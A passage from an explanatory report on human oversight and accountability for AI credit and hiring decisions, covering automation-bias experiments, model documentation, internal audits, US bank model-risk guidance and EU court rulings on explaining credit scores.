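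Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises in the deployer's office, under its deadlines. Article 14 also sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors, so an officer could know about automation bias and still approve every wrong refusal.

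### Agreement rises whether the model is right or wrong

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed a problem with those results in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time working alone and 75% with AI help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always following its advice.

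Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their studies, 1,626 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a written argument. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

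A more recent experiment separates these effects. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. A language model advised them, and the researchers chose listings for which its advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants saw a written explanation. Independently of that, half saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, as well as the overall verdict.

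| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people follow the AI's correct advice more often. People also caught its wrong advice slightly less often, though that drop could be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points because people agreed with the AI more and it was usually right. There was no evidence that they had become better at telling good advice from bad.

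The separate verdicts raised accuracy by 4.9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.1 points when the AI was wrong. That is a net gain for an AI that is right 75% of the time, but if the same shifts held for one that was right less than about 55% of the time, accuracy would fall. A credit model with good overall accuracy could be that unreliable for an unusual group of applicants, and a more persuasive display would then make the officer worse at protecting them.

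Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions. Of those overrides, 32% were correct, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Random overrides would have been correct 25% of the time, so people could detect the AI's errors only a little better than chance. Even the group that saw both explanations and separate verdicts was right 66.9% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

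Larger reviews found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but predictions with explanations helped no more than predictions alone.

People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to how explanations affect them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), staff welcomed the explanations and spent time looking at them, but did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed factual claims with AI help and reported using the explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right but 48.1% when it was wrong, which is when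 they most needed to check.

### When explanations helped

Book reviews were the exception in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim independently than on whether they get an explanation. They also mention an experiment in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular.

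Task difficulty also seems to matter. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) studied when people make the effort to check an AI's predictions, and found explanations more valuable on hard tasks. That seems to conflict with the result for the law school questions, which were hard, yet explanations did not help. A likely reason is that those explanations were long arguments that took as much work to check as the question itself, and only 2% of participants reported using them for checking. An explanation probably helps on a hard task only if it makes checking quicker.

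This suggests that explanations will help the loan officer find errors in the data more than errors in the model. If the explanation lists a missed payment, the officer can check the account to see whether the applicant missed it. The officer has no similar way to check whether having many accounts and a missed payment together makes default more likely.

Explanations can also be wrong, and the team often cannot certify that they are faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified birds with AI support. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate, particularly the non-experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, incorrect explanations also made people worse at the task when they later did it without the AI.

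### Whether human review reduces discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments with working professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third decided alone, a third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

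The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Its explanations, which they produced with LIME, graded each characteristic with plus and minus signs, so an officer could see a man receive two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs. Participants still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

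The way participants were paid may explain part of this result. They earned money according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time, so they had a financial incentive to accept discriminatory advice. But real lenders can face the same incentive, so the experiment may be realistic in this respect.

Participants often ignored the AI, and chose the applicant it favored only about 55% of the time even when it found a clear difference between applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, but the discriminatory AI still shifted their choices.

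People followed the AI much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White ones. When the AI's bias was milder, at levels the researchers had measured in real language models, people's choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

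Wilson and colleagues matched the qualified candidates closely, so participants could use the AI as a tie-breaker without choosing a weaker candidate. The applicants in the Joint Research Centre's study differed in income, education and interview score, which gave the professionals more reasons to disagree with the AI. That may explain why they followed it less.

Evidence from actual recruiting is more favourable to human review. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. They divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means equal rates. The AI's top recommendations scored 0.699, recruiters who ignored its list scored 0.813, and recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for themselves scored 0.854.

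Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the gap between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect differences between the jobs. A comparison within the jobs where recruiters consulted the AI's list is more convincing. The AI's top candidates scored 0.710, and the candidates recruiters contacted from the list scored 0.791. The recruiters could not see names, photographs or gender, so they had less opportunity to discriminate than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Kaya and Bogers also had no data on who got the jobs.

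*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of explanation, a warning of possible ethnic bias in the AI's advice. The 48 participants, none of them experts, decided parole cases alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus the warning. They showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the warning than when they decided alone, but the improvement over AI advice without a warning was only marginal. The researchers had balanced the advice across groups and generated the bias figures at random, so the warnings gave no true information about a model. At most, the experiment suggests that a reminder about bias at the moment of decision can make people more careful.

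These results give no reason to assume that adding a reviewer will remove a model's bias. Human review helped at Jobindex, but the recruiters there were already fairer than the AI when working alone, and they had time to search for other candidates. The officer who reviews the refused applicant's file may have neither advantage.

### The argument that oversight protects the system

Critics of oversight mandates argue that a reviewer who rarely catches errors can be worse than none. The reviewer's presence reassures regulators and the public, so an organisation can adopt a model that they would not accept without human review. When the model causes harm, the organisation can point out that a person approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over,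 much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Ben Green applied a similar argument to public policy in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its proposed oversight works.

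The experiments support the premise that reviewers miss many errors. They measured decisions, not what happened after a harm, so they do not show how often organisations use reviewers to shield themselves from blame, or how often reviewers take the blame. Still, the loan officer fits the description, because the officer signs the refusal but did not choose the model and usually cannot test it.

Defenders of oversight can answer that people do more than catch errors. *Better Together*, an article on oversight and fairness under the AI Act, connects human review with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. For example, an applicant who missed a payment after a hospital stay may need someone who can take that into account. This is a reason to give loan officers real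 discretion, but it does not help an applicant whose officer accepts whatever the model recommends.

### What would make oversight work

Most organisations could design the reviewer's job better. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature on language models often refers to human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule.

Some evidence suggests that training helps. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a study in which a brief session on how a model's performance can vary across data made people rely on the model less when the data were unfamiliar. In the résumé experiment, taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, though no individual comparison was statistically significant. Experience alone may not be enough. In The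 Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Reviewers also need time. At Jobindex, where recruiters consulted the AI's list, the ratio for women rose from 0.734 among candidates they saw to 0.783 among those whose details they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to closer scrutiny, though the data are not enough to prove it. Some interfaces deliberately require more effort to accept the AI's advice. Mishra and colleagues note that this reduces over-reliance but gives the user extra work, which a bank that bought the model to save time may be unwilling to accept.

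Formal authority to overrule the model may not be enough either. In follow-up interviews, the Joint Research Centre's participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the AI should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they process. A loan officer who falls behind on a daily target by investigating refusals has little practical freedom to use their formal authority.

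An organisation can check whether this works by measuring overrides, but the overall rate can mislead. Most of the overrides in the used-car experiment were mistakes, though the 30.5% rate might look like healthy scepticism. The Joint Research Centre's professionals disagreed with the AI even more often and still discriminated. A useful record would show separately how many wrong outputs reviewers caught and how many right ones they reversed, both broken down by group.

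A lender cannot get these figures from ordinary business records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can instead mix test cases into the officer's queue, such as old loans with known outcomes or files with a planted error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* already recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. The lender would have to repeat the test, because people's behaviour changes. The same work cites a study in which Kentucky judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old habits.

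## How organisations record and challenge their own systems

A loan officer can reverse one refusal but usually cannot change the model that produced it. Changing the model requires evidence of a fault to reach someone who can delay its release, restrict its use or withdraw it. Suppose the team that built the lender's scoring model plans to fill in refusal letters automatically, giving the feature with the largest SHAP attribution as the reason. The refused applicant's letter would leave out the accounts she could close. A colleague outside the team could spot this before any letters go out, provided the team has written down how it chooses the reasons. Whether the team then changes the letters depends on how much weight the objection carries.

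### What the records contain

A datasheet describes a dataset through its creators' answers to a set of questions. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The questions cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose automating the answers because they want creators to think as they write.

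Some of these questions bear directly on explanations. One is whether the data are a sample from a larger set and, if so, whether that sample is representative. A lender would usually have to answer that its sample is not, because it knows who repaid only among the people it approved. Another question covers preprocessing, including sorting values into bands, which shifted the SHAP attributions for age in Patel's experiment. The answers may let a later researcher without access to the dataset reconstruct it. But Gebru and colleagues do not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains, so a sceptical reader still has to check it against the data.

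Teams under deadline pressure may skip writing datasheets, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping any training dataset without one out of the organisation's registry. It also says the datasheet should record how and why the team filled in missing values, so that the next user does not have to work this out.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections:

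- basic details, such as the developer, date and version
- intended uses, and uses the model is not suitable for
- factors that may affect performance, such as demographic group
- performance measures and decision thresholds
- evaluation data
- training data
- results, broken down by group
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues want results reported for combinations of groups as well as for single groups, and illustrate why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. Emma DeGraffenreid argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so separate figures for women and for Black employees would have hidden the exclusion of Black women.

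A later reader can find out from a card which version of the model was in use, what threshold it applied and what its developers knew about its errors. The reader may learn little about the training data, because Mitchell and colleagues accept that companies often cannot disclose it. Explanation methods are only an optional addition, so the lender's card could be complete and still omit how the bank chooses reasons for its letters. Chaturvedi and colleagues also point out that such documentation records what the developers intended, and the system in use may have changed since.

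Event logs record what the system did. For a language model, Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a record for each output that contains the model version, the prompt, any retrieved documents, the system's configuration and a measure of uncertainty. A comparable record for a credit decision would contain the applicant's data, the model version, the score, the threshold, and the explanation with its settings. If the lender has also kept the model, an investigator can recompute the score and check whether the reasons in the letter match the explanation. An investigator cannot tell from the log whether refusing the applicant was right. Chaturvedi and colleagues also found no standard format for these detailed records.

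How much detail a log needs depends on who will read it. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built systems in which several language models work together. One wanted logs that trace the communication between the models step by step. Another thought developers needed that much detail to isolate bugs, but summaries served users better. A third remarked that product descriptions very rarely list what a product cannot do. The model card's section on unsuitable uses is meant to provide this information. The interviewees were all early adopters at one company, so their views may not be typical.

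A company needs a record of decisions to show who knew about a problem and decided to go ahead anyway, because none of these documents shows that. US law requires makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, which documents the design, reviews, tests and changes at every stage of development. An equivalent for the lender's model would contain the objection to the refusal letters, the team's reply and the name of the manager who approved the release. EU law requires some technical documentation for high-risk systems, but a company can keep a decision file whether or not the law requires one.

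### An internal audit, stage by stage

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a five-stage procedure for a company's own auditors to examine an AI system before release.

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Compare the system's purpose with the company's stated principles and ask whom it might harm | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
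| Mapping | Find out who built which part, interview them and begin listing ways the system could fail | Map of the people and components involved; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Check that the team has supplied its documents, including datasheets and model cards | Checklist of documents |
| Testing | Try to provoke the failures on the list | Test results; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
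| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

Listing possible failures is a method from safety engineering, where it is called failure modes and effects analysis. The list draws on interviews and earlier incidents, and the auditors then test the possible failures in order of risk. The interviews also reveal choices that performance figures don't show. For example, a team that prefers false alarms to missed cases has made a value judgement, perhaps without discussing it.

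Raji and colleagues apply the procedure to two invented projects. In one, a photo-booth company wants a camera that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Mapping shows that the detector could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger, and in testing, the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups. The auditors could approve the product once the team retrains the model on more diverse data and leaves the automatic trigger off by default.

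The other project is a tool for detecting child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could end in a child's death. The company might delay the project to investigate whether the use is ethical and whether the team can make it safe enough, or cancel it. Comparing the two projects shows what kinds of findings should stop a release, but not whether a real company would give up a paying client.

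At the lender, the testing stage could catch the fault in the refusal letters. The auditors would generate letters for a set of test applicants and use counterfactuals to see whether changing the stated reason, or a factor the letter left out, would reverse the refusal. Engineers would then ask, as they will about any finding, how bad a result has to be before it blocks release. Raji and colleagues raise this question about unequal performance between groups and suggest that the field develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also leave each company to decide which systems need an audit, so a system could escape scrutiny because nobody selected it.

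Internal auditors have a large advantage over outsiders because they have more access. In finance, they can typically see any records and question any staff they need. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, and report mainly to its managers. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to be objective, and warn against audits that serve only to manage a company's reputation.

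### Separating builders, risk staff and auditors

Many large companies try to reduce this conflict by dividing responsibility for risk among three groups. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, calls this the three lines model. The people who build and use a system manage its risks from day to day. Risk and compliance staff set the rules and challenge the builders' work. Internal auditors check whether this arrangement works and report to the board, so that the managers they criticise cannot easily silence them.

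The bank's data scientists would document how it generates the reasons in its letters. A risk specialist would test the method and object to the missing accounts. An internal auditor would later check whether the bank had acted on a sample of such objections, but would not normally rebuild the model or repeat the specialist's tests.

The procedure by Raji and colleagues separates these jobs less strictly. Its auditors test the system themselves, may write documents that the team failed to produce, and draw up the repair plan with the engineers. This is practical in a company with no AI risk specialists, but auditors who helped write the documents and plan the repairs are poorly placed to judge them later. A company that adopts the procedure therefore needs someone else to check the audit team.

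### How banks challenge their models

Banks have had to consider how to challenge their own models for longer than most users of AI. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of statistical models. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), centres on independent validation and "effective challenge", which it defines as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

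Effective challenge differs from ordinary review because it requires the reviewer to have standing. If a junior validator correctly described the fault in the refusal letters but a sales manager with a launch date to meet overruled them, the review would not count as effective challenge under the regulators' definition.

Validation has three parts. Validators examine the model's design, including its assumptions and the data its developers chose. They compare its outputs with what actually happened, though in lending this comparison can cover only the applicants the bank approved. They also monitor whether the model keeps working as customers, products and markets change.

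Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The guidance allows exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. In those cases, it recommends telling affected people in the business about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This flexibility is reasonable in an emergency, but a launch deadline can also look like an urgent business need to the person responsible for meeting it. A bank can guard against this by having someone outside the business unit approve each exception and set an end date.

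Models from outside suppliers are harder to challenge because the supplier may withhold the code, data or method. The regulators still consider it important to validate these models and monitor their results. A lender that buys its scoring model could test its refusal letters on sample applicants even if it never sees how the model works.

### The US guidance in force in 2026

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the current guidance on model risk management on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion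 in assets.

Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The bank precedent therefore describes good practice in detail but has limited force, and a validator who loses an argument cannot point to a binding rule.

The guidance gives explainability a small role. When a model's theoretical basis is hard to evaluate, the guidance lists "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as alternatives. A bank could choose the comparison and validate a complicated model without explaining any of its outputs. The guidance sets no test of whether an explanation is faithful. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a misleading refusal letter would most clearly count as model risk if it exposed the bank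 to losses, for example through a lawsuit. Separate laws govern the reasons a lender must give an applicant.

The lender's scoring model falls within the guidance, which covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Generative AI produces text or other content, and agentic AI can take actions on a user's behalf. The OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examiners on these two types after an executive order of 2 October. The framework, which refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", has 16 components, including documentation, testing, internal audit and independent challenge. It suggests basing controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

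Other supervisors have begun to look at AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators were asking about AI in routine bank examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Such questions give a bank a practical reason to keep good records, even where the guidance is not enforceable.

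### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Organisations outside banking can adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which Chaturvedi and colleagues describe as the first international standard for an AI management system. A management system is the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run part of its work. The standard dates from December 2023 and shares its general structure with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security. Its controls cover AI policy, responsibilities, impact assessment, the AI system's life cycle, data, transparency and relationships with other companies. The organisation must also evaluate its own performance and make improvements.

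Adoption is voluntary. An organisation that wants a certificate hires an outside certification body, which examines the management system and decides whether it meets the standard. National accreditation schemes oversee these bodies. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which may be one department or product line, so a customer should check that it covers the AI system in question.

The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working process for managing AI within that scope, but not that a particular model is accurate or fair, or that its explanations are faithful. The lender could assign responsibilities, assess impacts, hold its reviews and earn a certificate while its letters still left out the applicant's accounts. A well-run management system should make someone more likely to find and correct that fault, but the evidence for such benefits is thin. Accredited certification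 began only in 2024 and 2025, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found little evidence even about adoption.

### Whether internal checks change decisions

Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models, published between January 2022 and March 2026, and rated how mature each kind of mechanism was. They rated model cards, datasheets and ordinary logging high. They rated human oversight medium because researchers had specified it widely but tested it mostly in simulations. They also rated committees, internal audits, incident response and management systems medium. These mechanisms are established in other fields, but few researchers have evaluated them for AI.

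A high rating for model cards means that the practice is well developed, not that cards have been shown to prevent bad releases. Chaturvedi and colleagues call documentation the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability. They also warn that a governance committee may meet without any record of it changing a deployment decision. Only 28 of the 122 studies were empirical case studies, and few of the studies tested whether incident response led to lasting change.

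The lack of recorded cases in which a review board changed anything is weak evidence either way, because companies rarely publish the boards' minutes. A board may also have influence before it meets, if teams fix faults because they expect difficult questions. The review covers language models and includes little on banks' longer experience with statistical models.

Documentation seems to have some influence on which models people choose. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded models. The result may not apply to managers deciding whether to stop the release of their own company's product, because they have much more to lose.

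Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people inside organisations often knew about the risks before industrial disasters but did not act on them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the shuttle's rubber seals could fail in cold weather. Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities concerning a new subsystem on its 737 MAX aircraft. It argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. Both the shuttle and the 737 MAX flew even though information about the risks existed.

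Kroll and colleagues call current AI audits and documentation "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" because the people who use them have not established how they lead to safer outcomes. Staff may come to treat completing the paperwork as the goal, and accurate paperwork can contain a mistake that nobody recognises. For example, the developers of a US healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients spent far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but missed this problem. A model card could have described the use of costs correctly, but it would have helped only if a reader asked whether costs were a good measure of illness.

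That is a reason to give critics more influence, and Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety positions and incentives for people who persistently look for problems. They also recommend that organisations examine themselves critically after near misses. At the lender, a near miss might be a refusal based on a missed payment that the bank had recorded by mistake. If the loan officer notices and approves the loan, the applicant is not harmed, but the same recording error may affect hundreds of other people. The officer's report is useful only if someone searches for those cases, corrects the data and checks that the error has stopped.

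Organisations often ignore such warnings. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed or injured several patients in the 1980s. Kroll and colleagues attribute the repeated dismissal of incidents to overconfidence in the machine's design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators. They find a similar reluctance to hear bad news in parts of the technology industry. A bank that counts each error against the department that reports it would probably receive few reports.

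Internal checks can also come too late. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, defence and government in March and April 2026. A manager at a national ministry reported that 94% of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. A review board could no longer block the tools before use, because staff had already adopted them.

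Bosch and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that controls should fit the authority an organisation gives to its AI, since too few create risk and too many create needless friction. By that reasoning, a tool that suggests wording for internal emails may need little more than a usage policy, while a model that refuses loans needs a validator who can stop it.

An organisation could find out whether its checks work by recording how many releases its reviewers delayed, restricted or refused, what the teams changed in response, and how long the changes took. The number of refusals alone would mislead, because a low count could mean either a timid board or careful teams. The bank could also give its validators a model with a deliberate fault, much as it can plant errors in a loan officer's queue. If the validators miss the fault, they lack expertise or time. If they report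 it and managers approve the release anyway, they lack the standing that effective challenge requires.

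## The explanation owed to a person affected by a decision

A bank's validators may find the fault in its refusal letters, but the refused applicant has no part in their work. She learns only what the bank chooses to tell her, unless the law entitles her to more. In the European Union, that entitlement comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In a dispute over a phone contract, the EU's highest court made it much clearer how the entitlement applies to credit scores.

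### A refused phone contract in Vienna

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) describes the case in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

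Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that what the agency had told her did not let her understand how it had reached the score, and that the agency had broken the law.

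The ruling was final, but the agency gave her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so on the ground that the agency had already told her enough. CK took the council to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data the agency had processed as factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
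- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could have used it to check whether the agency had applied the rule it described.

A phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of her credit profile, although the score the credit agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing. Even a perfectly clear account of that score would not have explained the refusal, so she had good reason to want to check what the agency told her. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether people have a right to verify what a company tells them, and warned that without one, a company could give false information.

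### When a credit score counts as a decision

The CJEU suspended CK's case until it had decided another case about credit scores. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

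In the earlier case, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders who used them made the decisions. If that were right, an applicant could be left with an agency that had made no decision and a lender that did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The National Law Review reports that the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders behaved, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman points out that the duty to comply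 with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one company supplied to another. It leaves open a harder case, in which a bank calculates its own scores and a loan officer signs every refusal. The bank could argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person made the decision. The applicant could reply that the officer draws strongly on the score, though accepting that reply would extend the judgment. The outcome would probably depend on how officers behave. The bank's argument would be weak if they followed the score closely, as people did with mildly biased recommendations in the résumé experiment, and better if they often disagreed with it, as the professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

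### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to access and easy to understand, and it must let her see which of her personal data the agency used. A company must explain its system even if the system is complicated.

Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. The judgment therefore rules out sending a customer pages of technical documentation, which a company might find easiest. It leaves open whether a formula could be useful to a court or an expert.

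The Court based what an explanation must contain on its purpose, which is to help people understand the reasons for an automated decision so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. The bank in the earlier example could tell the refused applicant that she would have scored 40 with a typical number of accounts. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide whether such a statement would be enough for CK.

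The word "actually" matters because of the contradictory score. An accurate description of a calculation that played no part in the refusal would not be enough. If the agency had withheld the profile it made for the phone company, CK could obtain it under her general right of access to her data, and the agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the score it had given her.

The Court did not give CK a general right to verify the explanation herself. She can check her own data through the right of access, but the expert's list of scores would have involved other people's data. The Court treated that problem the same way as trade secrets.

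### Trade secrets

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data where access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

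This stops the company from judging its own claim to secrecy. It also lets at least one outsider compare the explanation with the system. But the applicant depends on an authority or judge having the time and expertise to examine a scoring model, and she may have to argue about material she cannot see.

The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK's victory in October 2019, and its ruling did not end the dispute. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU interprets EU law and the national court must then decide the case. Few people would pursue a 10-euro phone contract for that long. CK's persistence may help others more than it helped her, since courts across the EU have to follow the ruling in similar cases.

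### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many decisions in which a human makes the final choice. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as the bank's scoring model. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then owes that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

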